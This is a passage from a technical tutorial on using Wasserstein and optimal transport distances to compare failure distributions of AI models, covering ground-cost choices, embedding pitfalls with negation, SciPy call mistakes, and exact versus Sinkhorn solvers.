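The bracket is the probability left unmatched on the two sides. For models A and B, the best plan leaves 0.01 in place and creates 0.09, which again gives a total of $0.09\,c$. The two remedies agree whenever the failure rates add up to no more than 1. Physicists led by Komiske had already used a form of partial transport to compare particle collisions with different total energies. *Which Metric on the Space of Collider Events?* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) analyses the general version and shows that the best plan never moves anything farther than $2c$, because deleting it and creating it elsewhere adds less to the total than moving it. With $c = 1$, the 0.012 above would fall to 0.008.

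Another version lets the row and column totals of the plan miss their targets in either direction, and charges for the mismatch with a KL penalty:

$$\min_{\pi \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,d(i,j) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1, A) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2, B).$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the row and column totals, and $\mathrm{KL}(u,v) = \sum_i \big(u_i \log (u_i/v_i) - u_i + v_i\big)$ extends the usual formula to totals other than 1. *RadOT-Eval* (2026), which presents a method for scoring radiology reports, compares both this version and a partial one with ordinary transport. Peyré and Cuturi note that if the two totals are equal, letting $\tau \to \infty$ recovers ordinary transport.

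For models A and B, the KL version gives $\tau(\sqrt{0.10} - \sqrt{0.01})^2 \approx 0.047\,\tau$. It would give only $0.014\,\tau$ for a rise from 10% to 19%, whereas partial transport gives $0.09\,c$ both for that rise and for the rise from 1% to 10%. The KL version therefore suits a tester who thinks nine extra failures per hundred runs matter more in a model that seldom failed before. A tester who thinks every extra failure counts the same would do better with partial transport.

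## Choosing the ground cost and the order p

After defining the two failure distributions, the tester has to decide how far apart any two outcomes are. Cuturi and Avis point out in *Ground Metric Learning* (2011) that the ground metric is the only parameter of a transport distance. They argue that no single choice suits every problem, even when the outcomes are the same.

The ground cost encodes the analyst's judgement of which failures are alike. Suppose a chatbot that once leaked home addresses now leaks medical records. An analyst who classes both as privacy failures would say little has changed, while one who thinks about the people harmed might say a lot has. More test runs can't settle this, because the two analysts disagree about what counts as similar.

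### Numbered levels and grids

When actions differ only in the amount of one thing, as with the darkness levels, numbering them gives a distance with a readable unit but assumes that the steps are equal. Suppose the five levels let through 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the light. A photographer would call these steps equal because each one halves the light, but in percentage points the first step is 50 and the last is 6.25. Both scales are defensible, but $Q_2$ is three times as far from $P$ as $Q_1$ is with equal steps and seven times as far in percentage points.

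If the grid has several factors, the tester also has to decide how much a change in one counts relative to a change in another. Suppose the tester rotates the photographs by up to 90 degrees as well as darkening them. In one fine-tuned version, 0.4 of the failures move by two darkness levels, and in another, 0.4 move by 30 degrees. Adding up the raw differences gives distances of 0.8 and 12, so the rotation looks far more important, but only because a degree is a small unit.

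The usual remedy is to divide each factor's difference by its range. With $a$ for darkness and $r$ for rotation, the ground cost becomes

$$d = \frac{|a-a'|}{4} + \frac{|r-r'|}{90}.$$

*Generating and Imputing Tabular Data via Diffusion and Flow-based Gradient-Boosted Trees* (2023) uses a cost of this kind, the Gower distance, for tables that mix numbers and categories. In the example, the two distances become 0.2 and 0.13, which reverses their order. But the tester also chooses the range. If the rotations had stopped at 45 degrees, the second distance would be 0.27 and the order would reverse again.

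A better exchange rate comes from something outside the test grid. If people find a photograph rotated by 15 degrees about as hard to recognise as one darkened by one level, then 30 degrees counts as two levels, and both versions are 0.8 levels from the original.

Factors without an order, such as an object's colour, need their own distance rule. *Transformers for Tabular Data* (2025) warns against encoding categories as columns of zeros and ones and then using Euclidean distance. That puts any two different colours $\sqrt{2}$ apart, which is unrelated to the units of the other columns. Gower's rule assigns a distance of 1 to any change of category. This is tidier, but it makes a change from red to blue as large as a change from full light to near darkness.

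### Trees and severities

Developers often sort harmful outputs into a tree of broad categories that divide into narrower ones. The ground distance between two outputs can then be the length of the path between their categories in the tree. For example, if "violence" divides into threats and weapon instructions, "privacy" divides into home addresses and medical records, and every link has length 1, then threats are 2 away from weapon instructions and 4 away from either kind of privacy harm.

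The Wasserstein distance on a tree has a simple formula. For each link $e$, of length $w_e$, compare the probability that lies below it in the two distributions:

$$W_1(P,Q) = \sum_e w_e\,\big|P(\text{below } e) - Q(\text{below } e)\big|.$$

If 0.3 of the failures move from threats to weapon instructions, they cross two links and the distance is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If they move from threats to home addresses instead, they cross four links and the distance is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Sommerfeld and Munk note that points on a line are the special case of a tree with a single branch.

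The main objection to trees is that their distances depend on the choices of whoever builds them. When Sommerfeld and Munk compared the bacteria in stool samples, they avoided the evolutionary tree that earlier researchers had used, because building it involved many parameter choices. A taxonomy of harms has the same problem. If its designers divided privacy into three layers of subcategories and fraud into one, two privacy harms can be further apart than two frauds merely because the designers divided privacy more finely.

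Another option is to give each outcome a severity score $s(i)$ and use $d(i,j) = |s(i)-s(j)|$. The distance is then in units of harm, which is often what a safety analyst wants. However, outcomes with equal scores are at distance zero. If a leaked medical record and a wrong drug dose both score 7, a model can switch entirely from one to the other without any change in $W_1$. Adding a small fixed charge for any change of outcome fixes this and makes the cost a true metric. The scores themselves remain a matter of opinion, and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 8 to 9. (Survey scales, which some studies of language models use, raise the same question.)

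### What happens when the numbers are arbitrary

Many actions have no natural ordering. For example, a tester might rewrite prompts in four ways and record which rewrites make each of three chatbots fail.

| Share of failures | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Capitals | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Role-play | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Translation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

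If the tester numbers the edits from 0 to 3 in this order and uses $|i-j|$, then $W_1(A,B) = 0.4$ and $W_1(A,C) = 1.2$. If a colleague sorts the list alphabetically instead, so that capitals becomes 0, role-play 1, translation 2 and typos 3, the same calculation gives $W_1(A,B) = 1.2$ and $W_1(A,C) = 0.4$. B is now further from A than C is, although the failures are the same.

Longer lists make this worse. With 1,000 edits in random order, two given edits are 334 places apart on average. Moving 0.4 of the probability between them gives an average distance of about 133, with a possible range of 0.4 to 399.6. An easy check is to shuffle the order and recalculate. If the distance changes and nobody can justify the original order, the distance is meaningless.

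Testers can make a similar mistake with the standard Python function, `scipy.stats.wasserstein_distance`, which takes observed values first and probabilities as optional weights. If a tester passes it only the two columns of probabilities, the function treats them as observed values and ignores which edit each one belongs to. For models A and C it returns 0, because both columns contain 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

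If the ground cost is 1 between any two different actions, the distance no longer depends on how the actions are numbered. $W_1$ then equals TV, as the first section showed, and is 0.4 for both B and C. This is the right choice when the tester knows nothing about which actions are alike. It is still a judgement, because it treats typos as equally far from capitals and from a translation.

A tester with a little knowledge can use a little of it. For example, typos and capitals both leave the words unchanged, so the tester might charge 0.5 between them and 1 for every other pair. B is then 0.2 from A, and C is still 0.4 from A. (A table of symmetric charges always satisfies the triangle inequality if the largest is at most twice the smallest.)

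Distances between unordered actions can also be computed from their effects. *NomadBBO* (2026), which describes a Python optimisation framework, collects the results for each category and computes the one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the results of two categories. A safety tester could do this with the harm scores of a chatbot's replies, so that two edits are close if they lead to similar scores. The method needs at least one valid observation per category, and in practice many more to be reliable. The distances also depend on which chatbot's replies were scored, so the tester should compute them once, from a reference model, and use them for every comparison.

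### Learning the cost from successes and failures

Designing a cost by hand takes time and knowledge of the field, and *A Riemannian Approach to Ground Metric Learning for Optimal Transport* (2024) warns that a poor design leads to poor transport plans. Cuturi and Avis instead learn the ground metric from distributions labelled as similar or different. Their algorithm, which they tested on image classification, adjusts the table of ground distances to bring similar distributions close together and move different ones far apart. It finds only a locally best table, so the result depends on the starting table. People who test AI models rarely have failure distributions with such labels.

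Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, learn a space of test conditions from labels that are easier to get: whether a robot succeeded or failed. They begin with runs of a robot arm under known changes, such as a differently coloured object or dimmer light. One neural network processes the camera image from each run, and another processes a short text describing the change. A further layer combines their outputs into a list of 512 numbers, $e_i$, which is the run's position in the space. Training reduces the errors of a classifier that predicts success or failure, and at the same time reduces

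$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j}\Big[\mathbf{1}[y_i = y_j]\,d_{ij} + \mathbf{1}[y_i \ne y_j]\,\max(0,\ m - d_{ij})\Big], \qquad d_{ij} = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_2,$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome of run $i$. The first term pulls together runs with the same outcome. The second pushes apart runs with different outcomes until they are at least $m$ apart.

A reinforcement-learning agent then searches the space for failures. It can try many points without moving the robot, because it takes each point's outcome from the nearest known run.

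Several results suggest that distance in this space is related to success and failure. On 21 variations that the agent had not seen in training, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%, depending on the simulated task. Sagar and colleagues dimmed a red light over five runs, whose distances from the first run were 0, 0.22, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.67, in the same order as the brightness. The largest step, 0.35, came between the second and third runs, where the robot went from failing to succeeding. Five runs is a small sample, but the training should produce this pattern. Fine-tuning the robot's policy on failures that the agent selected raised its accuracy from 68% to 93%, compared with 85% for fine-tuning on all known failures, though this supports the search more than the distances.

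Distance in the space has a drawback as a ground cost for comparing failure distributions, because the loss pulls all failures together, whatever caused them. If training reduced the first term of the loss to zero, all failures would sit at a single point, and the Wasserstein distance between any two failure distributions would be zero.

But Sagar and colleagues also judge the space by how closely its table of similarities between actions matches an ideal table in which each action resembles only itself. The mean squared error was 0.18 with images, text and the loss above, and 0.84 without that loss. A space that matched the ideal would put every pair of different actions equally far apart, so $W_1$ would again be a multiple of TV. A useful ground cost lies between these extremes, with some failures closer together than others. Neither the loss nor the test directly rewards this.

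The space also depends on the robot policy that produced the training runs, so a tester comparing two policies should choose one space in advance and use it for both. The appendix of *RoboMD* reports a "Wasserstein error" over 21 changes, mostly of colour or size, but doesn't give the ground cost, so readers can't tell whether reordering the colours would alter the figures.

### Text embeddings and negation

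For free text, the obvious ground cost is a distance between embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from sentences. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. One minus the cosine similarity violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric. For example, with vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two steps of 0.29 add up to less than the direct distance of 1. The straight-line distance between vectors of length 1 is a metric, and it equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them.

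Changing the formula for the ground cost does not help if the embedding puts opposite instructions close together. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check missed all 56 changes Frias tried. In one, "withhold the study drug" became "administer the study drug", and the cosine similarity was 0.96. If one model always gave the first instruction and another always gave the second, the transport cost between them, using one minus the cosine, would be only 0.04.

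When the ground cost comes from embeddings, it can be higher for a harmless rewording than for a reversal of meaning. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original, and the ninth rated the two equally. One model gave 0.88 for the paraphrase and 0.96 for the negation, so if the ground cost is one minus the similarity, it is three times as high for the paraphrase. But among pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation in 77% of cases. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that two audio search models also placed a query at least as close to its negation as to a paraphrase.

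Frias attributes much of this to wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of the words, and cosine similarity falls as more words change. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same amount of word overlap, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher score 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind, but the result suggests that the better models' embeddings do reflect the reversal. This doesn't help much in choosing a ground cost, because real outputs are not matched for word overlap.

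*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) reports a similar gap for sentiment. A simple classifier could distinguish positive from negative sentences by their embeddings with up to 91% accuracy. Yet across 11 embedding models, pairs of sentences with the same sentiment were on average only 0.003 to 0.064 more similar than pairs with opposite sentiment. In the four models for which the paper gives the figure, the direction separating positive from negative accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation in the embeddings, so the similarity scores mostly reflected other differences.

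Moghadasi then trained a small extra network to emphasise sentiment. This widened the gap at least sevenfold, but lowered the embeddings' correlation with human ratings of general similarity by about 0.4. Adding the network's output to the original embedding, instead of replacing it, reduced this drop to between 0.02 and 0.12.

A simpler repair is to label each output for the property that matters, such as whether it recommends the drug, and add a fixed charge $\lambda$ when the labels differ:

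$$d(i,j) = \lVert e_i - e_j \rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{labels differ}].$$

With unit-length embeddings and $\lambda = 1$, the two drug instructions are 1.28 apart instead of 0.28. The tester then needs a reliable way to assign the labels. Any embedding is worth testing first on a few dozen pairs whose correct ranking by distance is obvious.

### How p weights rare, large changes

The order $p$ determines how much a long move counts compared with many short ones. Suppose every case starts at 0 on a severity scale from 0 to 10. One update moves 0.1% of cases to 10, and another raises every case by 0.05.

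| | 0.1% of cases move from 0 to 10 | Every case moves by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $W_1$ | $0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$ | 0.05 |
| $W_2$ | $\sqrt{0.001 \times 10^2} \approx 0.316$ | 0.05 |

The small general rise gives a $W_1$ distance five times that of the rare jump, but under $W_2$ the rare jump's distance is about six times that of the general rise. If a fraction $f$ of the cases moves a distance $D$ and the rest stay where they are, $W_p = f^{1/p} D$, so $W_p$ depends less on $f$ and more on $D$ as $p$ grows. In this example the two updates have equal $W_p$ distances at about $p = 1.3$.

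An analyst who worries about rare disasters may therefore prefer $p = 2$, but $W_2$ emphasises long moves in either direction, so a model whose worst 0.1% of cases improve from 10 to 0 also scores 0.316. It also treats a move from 0 to 1 the same as a move from 9 to 10. If the step from 9 to 10 is the one at which people die, it makes more sense to keep $p = 1$ and widen the gaps at the top of the severity scale.

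$W_1$ is also easier to interpret because it is an average distance. With 1,000 cases, 0.1% is a single case, so a $W_2$ of 0.316 could come from one run. Sommerfeld and Munk show that when two samples come from the same distribution, halving the typical distance between them takes about four times as much data for $p = 1$ and 16 times as much for $p = 2$. $W_1$ is the better default for most comparisons, but it helps to report $W_2$ as well when rare, large changes matter.

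### Trying several defensible costs

Reasonable people can disagree about the ground cost, so the tester should check whether the conclusion depends on it. If a second cost lies between $a$ and $b$ times the first for every pair of outcomes, then the cost of every transport plan changes by a factor between $a$ and $b$, and so does $W_1$. In the darkness example, $Q_2$ is three times as far from $P$ as $Q_1$ is. If each ground distance is wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction, this ratio shrinks by a factor of at most $1.5^2 = 2.25$, so $Q_2$ is still further away.

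For larger disagreements, the tester can compute the distance under each cost. Let $Q_3 = (0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0,\ 0.7)$ be the failure distribution of a third fine-tuned version, in which all the failures at level 3 have moved to level 4.

| Ground cost and order | $P$ to $Q_1$ | $P$ to $Q_2$ | $P$ to $Q_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, $p = 1$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal steps, $p = 2$ | 0.63 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
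| First step ten times as long, $p = 1$ | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Percentage points of light, $p = 1$ | 5 | 35 | 3.75 |
| 1 for every change, $p = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rows have different units, so only comparisons within a row make sense. $Q_2$ has moved furthest in every row except the last, which ignores how near the darkness levels are to each other. A tester who believes that the order of the levels matters can report with some confidence that $Q_2$ has moved furthest. The order of $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ is less certain, because it reverses when the tester measures darkness in percentage points of light. The report should give both orders and state the assumption behind each.

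The tester should choose the list of costs before computing any distances. Otherwise it is easy to keep trying costs until one makes a new model look close to the old one. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), a library of 60 data-quality measures for medical AI, urges users to record why they chose a measure and which settings they used. For a Wasserstein distance, that record should include the full table of ground costs, or the rule that generates it, so that someone who disagrees with the costs can substitute others and repeat the calculation.

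## Exact and Sinkhorn computation, and where they run out of room

The tester computes the Wasserstein distance from two distributions and a table of ground costs. If the outcomes lie on a line, sorting them is enough. Otherwise, the tester usually chooses between an exact solver for the linear program and the Sinkhorn algorithm, which solves an approximate version of the problem. Either one finishes almost instantly on a laptop with a few hundred outcomes, but with tens of thousands, the table of costs may not fit in memory.

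### The network simplex method

The network simplex method starts from a valid but wasteful transport plan and improves it step by step. Suppose a tester sorts failures into two kinds, day and night, with a ground distance of 1 between them, and wants the distance from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6). One valid plan is

| | To day | To night |
|---|---|---|
| From day | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| From night | 0.3 | 0 |

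which has a transport cost of 0.9.

The algorithm gives every row a price $f$ and every column a price $g$, chosen so that $f(i) + g(j)$ equals the ground cost for each pair that the plan uses. These are the vendor's prices from the dual problem. Fixing $f(\text{day}) = 0$ gives $g(\text{day}) = 0$, $g(\text{night}) = 1$ and $f(\text{night}) = 1$. The algorithm then checks the unused pair, night to night, whose prices add up to 2 but whose ground cost is 0. Each unit of probability sent from night to night therefore lowers the plan's total cost by 2.

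To keep the row and column totals correct, the algorithm must add the same amount to day-to-day as to night-to-night and subtract it from the other two entries. It can shift at most 0.3, because the night-to-day entry then reaches zero. This step is called a pivot. The new plan keeps 0.4 at day and 0.3 at night and moves 0.3 from day to night, for a cost of 0.3. After the prices are recalculated, those for the only unused pair, night-to-day, add up to −1, which is below its ground cost of 1. Using that pair would not lower the total cost, so the plan is optimal.

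With $n$ outcomes, the method works the same way on plans that use $2n-1$ pairs. These pairs form a tree linking rows to columns, so each price can be computed from its neighbour's. Adding one more pair creates exactly one loop, along which the method can shift probability.

The number of pivots is hard to predict. *A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) gives bounds for whole-number data, such as counts of failures. Let $S$ be the total count and $C$ the largest ground cost. Under any rule for choosing the next pair, the basic method needs at most $n^3 S C$ pivots and $n^5 S C$ steps. Dantzig's rule, which always takes the pair with the largest saving, lowers the running time to the order of $n^3 S \log(nSC)$. The best versions remove $S$ altogether and run in time of order

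$$n^3 \log n\, \log(nC).$$

*A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* (2025) credits Orlin with the first proof that the method runs in polynomial time and Tarjan with a bound of this last form.

Measured running times grow a little more slowly. *The Shortlist Method for Fast Computation of the Earth Mover's Distance* (2014) gives an expected exponent somewhat below 3, based on earlier studies. With an exponent of 3, going from 125 outcomes to 15,625 multiplies the work by about two million. *Efficient and Accurate Optimal Transport with Mirror Descent and Conjugate Gradients* (2023) compared an exact network simplex solver on a CPU with an approximate solver on a GPU. The GPU solver's running time grew roughly as $n^2$ to $n^{2.5}$, and at similar accuracy its advantage was larger at 16,384 outcomes than at 4,096. For a few thousand outcomes or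 fewer, the exact solver is the better choice because it has no accuracy setting to justify.

### Passing probabilities to a routine that expects samples

Calling a library routine incorrectly can do more damage than using a slow solver. The previous section described a call that passes only probabilities to SciPy's one-dimensional function, *wasserstein_distance*, which then treats them as observed values. According to the function's documentation, probabilities belong in the third and fourth arguments, `u_weights` and `v_weights`.

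For the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) on positions 0, 1 and 2, the cumulative shares differ by 0.6 at each of the two boundaries between positions, so $W_1 = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$.

```python
from scipy.stats import wasserstein_distance

p, q = [0.7, 0.2, 0.1], [0.1, 0.2, 0.7]
wasserstein_distance(p, q)                        # 0.0 (wrong)
wasserstein_distance([0, 1, 2], [0, 1, 2], p, q)  # 1.2 (right)
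```

More often, the wrong call returns a small positive number, which looks less suspicious than a zero. This number is the average gap between the two lists of probabilities after sorting. For the darkness distributions $P$ and $Q_2$ it is 0.08, while the true distance is 1.2. Since each list of $n$ probabilities adds up to 1, the result cannot exceed $2/n$. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens it is always below 0.000008, so any two language models will seem almost identical.

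SciPy's multidimensional function, `wasserstein_distance_nd`, allows a different mistake. A tester who passes each probability vector as a single row gets 0.85 for the example above, because the function treats the vectors as two points in three-dimensional space and returns the straight-line distance between them. It also has no argument for a table of ground costs. In the Python Optimal Transport package (POT), `ot.emd2(p, q, C)` takes two probability vectors and a cost table. But POT's one-dimensional routine takes values first and weights second, as SciPy's does. It also returns $W_p$ raised to the power $p$, according to Debian's copy of the source code, `solver_1d.py`, so the caller has to take the $p$th root.

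A quick test catches all of these errors. It compares a distribution with all its probability on the first outcome to one with all its probability on the last. The routine should return the ground distance between those two outcomes, which is 2 here, but the wrong one-dimensional call returns 0.

### From the entropic problem to the Sinkhorn algorithm

The Sinkhorn algorithm solves a modified problem. Write $c(i,j) = d(i,j)^p$ for the cost per unit of probability. Entropic regularization adds a second term to the transport cost:

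$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j)\,c(i,j) \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} \pi(i,j) \log \frac{\pi(i,j)}{P(i)\,Q(j)},$$

with the same marginal constraints as before. The new term is the KL divergence from the plan to $P(i)\,Q(j)$, the plan that ignores distance. A large $\varepsilon$ pulls the solution towards that spread-out plan, and as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero the problem turns back into ordinary transport.

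To solve it, attach a price $f(i)$ to each row constraint and $g(j)$ to each column constraint, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(i,j)$ to zero:

$$c(i,j) + \varepsilon \log \frac{\pi(i,j)}{P(i)\,Q(j)} + \varepsilon - f(i) - g(j) = 0.$$

Absorbing the constant $\varepsilon$ into $f(i)$ and solving for the plan gives

$$\pi(i,j) = P(i)\,Q(j)\,e^{(f(i) + g(j) - c(i,j))/\varepsilon}.$$

The exponential is never negative, so the constraint $\pi \ge 0$ takes care of itself. The formula also reduces $n^2$ unknown entries to $2n$ unknown prices. Now collect everything that depends only on the row into $u(i) = P(i)\,e^{f(i)/\varepsilon}$, everything that depends only on the column into $v(j) = Q(j)\,e^{g(j)/\varepsilon}$, and the rest into $K(i,j) = e^{-c(i,j)/\varepsilon}$, which Peyré and Cuturi call the Gibbs kernel. Then

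$$\pi(i,j) = u(i)\,K(i,j)\,v(j).$$

Solving the row constraints for $u$ and the column constraints for $v$ gives the two steps of the algorithm:

$$u(i) \leftarrow \frac{P(i)}{\sum_j K(i,j)\,v(j)}, \qquad v(j) \leftarrow \frac{Q(j)}{\sum_i K(i,j)\,u(i)}.$$

The first step rescales the rows to their right totals, which usually makes the column totals wrong. The second rescales the columns to their right totals, which makes the row totals wrong again, but by less than before. Repeating the two steps converges to the solution.

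### Working with logarithms

In this form the algorithm breaks down when $\varepsilon$ is small. The smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is about $5 \times 10^{-324}$, whose natural logarithm is about −745, so the computer stores $K(i,j)$ as zero when $c(i,j)/\varepsilon$ exceeds about 745. A row of zeros then leads to division by zero. With a largest cost of 1, this can happen once $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.0013. Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, ran a fast version of Sinkhorn without logarithms at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ on pairs of images. Depending on the image size, it returned infinite or undefined dual variables for 19% to 37% of the pairs with squared distances, and for 65% to 90% with city-block distances.

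The remedy is to update the prices themselves. Taking logarithms of the two steps gives

$$f(i) \leftarrow -\varepsilon \log \sum_j e^{\log Q(j) + (g(j) - c(i,j))/\varepsilon},$$

and the same with rows and columns exchanged for $g(j)$. Before exponentiating, the program subtracts the largest exponent in the sum and adds it back after taking the logarithm. The largest term is then exactly 1, so the sum can neither overflow nor vanish. In the pseudocode below, LSE stands for this "log-sum-exp" operation.

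```
input: P, Q (all entries positive), cost table c, epsilon, tolerance
f = 0, g = 0
repeat:
    for each row i:
        f[i] = -epsilon * LSE over j of (log Q[j] + (g[j] - c[i,j]) / epsilon)
    for each column j:
        g[j] = -epsilon * LSE over i of (log P[i] + (f[i] - c[i,j]) / epsilon)
    for each row i:
        row[i] = sum over j of P[i] * Q[j] * exp((f[i] + g[j] - c[i,j]) / epsilon)
    error = sum over i of |row[i] - P[i]|
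until error < tolerance
```

The stopping rule checks only the row totals, because each update of $g$ makes the column totals exact. *cuRegOT* (Qiu, 2026) points out that correct totals don't prove that a plan is good, since the plan $P(i)\,Q(j)$ has correct totals but may be far from optimal. The rule works because every plan the algorithm produces has the exponential form derived above, and the only plan of that form with the correct totals is the solution.

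The tolerance limits how far the plan's starting distribution can be from $P$. If the row errors add up to 0.002, the total variation distance between the two is 0.001. On the darkness scale, where the diameter is 4, their $W_1$ distance is then at most 0.004. A tester who wants to report two decimal places should therefore set a smaller tolerance.

### How much work Sinkhorn needs

Each iteration reads the whole cost table a fixed number of times, so its work grows as $n^2$. The number of iterations depends mainly on the accuracy required. *Low-Complexity Data-Parallel Earth Mover's Distance Approximations* (2018) quotes a bound by Altschuler and colleagues of order

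$$\frac{n^2 \log n}{\delta^3}$$

for a transport cost within $\delta$ of the optimum. Building the table from $m$-dimensional coordinates takes a further $n^2 m$ steps. In 2018 Dvurechensky and colleagues improved $\delta^3$ to $\delta^2$. Even so, ten times the accuracy can take a hundred times the work, whereas the exact method has no such term.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSinkhorn*, measured the effect of $\varepsilon$ on 10,000 points in 64 dimensions, using an Nvidia A100 GPU. Each iteration took 3.8 milliseconds at every $\varepsilon$, but convergence took 2,000 iterations at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (7.6 seconds), 4,000 at 0.05 (15.2 seconds) and 5,000 at 0.01 (19.1 seconds). These values of $\varepsilon$ are small relative to the transport cost, which was about 73. Because $\varepsilon$ has the same units as the cost, a value copied from another paper means little unless the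 costs are on the same scale. Qiu and Xu and Ma both divide the cost table by its largest entry first.

### The bias of regularization and the Sinkhorn divergence

The entropic plan costs more than the optimal plan, and the excess can be misleading when the two distributions are close. Take two identical distributions, (0.5, 0.5), with a cost of 0 for staying and 1 for moving. The exact distance is 0. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the kernel is 1 on the diagonal and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ off it. By symmetry, Sinkhorn only has to scale the whole table so that each row adds up to 0.5, which puts 0.440 in each diagonal entry and 0.060 in each of the others. The plan therefore has a transport cost of

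$$2 \times 0.0596 = 0.119,$$

although nothing needed to move.

The entropic plan minimises cost plus $\varepsilon$ times KL, so its total is no higher than the optimal plan's. KL is between 0 and $\log n$ for any valid plan, so the entropic plan's cost is biased upwards by at most $\varepsilon \log n$. With 15,625 outcomes, $\log n$ is 9.7, so guaranteeing a bias below 0.01 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.001.

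Subtracting a fixed correction does not work, because the bias varies. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) from the day-and-night example have an entropic plan cost of 0.314. The bias is only 0.014, compared with 0.119 for the identical pair. Regularization therefore shrinks the difference in cost between the two pairs from 0.3 to 0.195.

The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the cost that each distribution has against itself:

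$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q) = \mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

Here $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ is the full minimum, including the KL term. If $P = Q$, the three terms cancel and the divergence is zero. For the day-and-night pair at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it is $0.394 - \tfrac12(0.248 + 0.274) = 0.133$. Computing the divergence takes three Sinkhorn runs instead of one.

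| $\varepsilon$ | Plan cost, (0.5, 0.5) to itself | Plan cost, (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6) | Sinkhorn divergence, (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.314 | 0.133 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.300 | 0.255 |
| 0.01 | 0 (rounded) | 0.300 | 0.296 |
| Exact | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

So the divergence gets the zero right but can be well below $W_1$ elsewhere. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the plain plan cost is much the better estimate of 0.3. A tester who wants to know whether two distributions differ at all should prefer the divergence, and one who wants to report a distance in darkness levels should use an exact solver or the plan cost at a small $\varepsilon$. (With many closely spaced outcomes the bias fades more slowly than in this table, because the plan spreads probability over every neighbour whose cost is comparable to $\varepsilon$.)

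The divergence also does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the bound on total change over several model updates no longer holds. In addition, the proof that it is never negative requires the kernel $K$ to be positive definite, which is true for straight-line distances and their squares but not for every table a tester might write by hand.

### The size of the cost table

In their usual form, both methods keep the whole table of ground costs in memory. A 64-bit number takes eight bytes, so a table for $n$ items takes $8n^2$ bytes. A test grid with three factors at five levels each has 125 actions, and one with six such factors has 15,625. Some language models have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

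| Outcomes | Entries in the cost table | Memory in 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 125 actions | 15,625 | 125 kB |
| 15,625 actions | 244 million | 2 GB |
| 65,536 points | 4.3 billion | 34 GB |
| 256,000 tokens | 65.5 billion | 524 GB |

The first table is trivial to store, and the second fits on an ordinary laptop. The third needs a data-centre GPU such as the A100, which has up to 80 GB of memory. The fourth would need seven A100s for the table alone. Storing the kernel or the plan as well doubles the memory needed, and using 32-bit numbers halves it, but neither changes which machine can handle the vocabulary.

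### What the GPU solvers of 2026 change

Three solvers published in 2026 attack different parts of the problem. FlashSinkhorn, by Ye and colleagues, never stores the table. For squared straight-line distance,

$$c(i,j) = \lVert x_i\rVert^2 + \lVert y_j\rVert^2 - 2\,x_i \cdot y_j,$$

so the only part that involves both points is a dot product. Each log-sum-exp update then has the same form as the attention step in a language model, and Ye and colleagues borrow a technique from fast attention software. The GPU loads small blocks of points into its fastest memory, computes their costs there, updates a running total for each row and discards the costs.

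On 10,000 points in 64 dimensions, FlashSinkhorn ran ten iterations in 8.2 milliseconds, compared with 54.0 for a solver that stores the table and 125.5 for an older one that does not. The table-storing solver moved 98 GB through the GPU's main memory, while FlashSinkhorn moved 0.08 GB. Convergence, however, required thousands of iterations. In 1,024 dimensions, which is typical of text embeddings, FlashSinkhorn was slower, taking 1.4 to 2 times as long as the table-storing solver when the table fit in memory.

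FlashSinkhorn works only for costs with this dot-product structure. Cosine distance has it, and so does a squared distance plus a penalty for differing labels, like the one suggested earlier for reversed instructions. This rules out the unsquared distance, which a tester needs for $W_1$ between embeddings.

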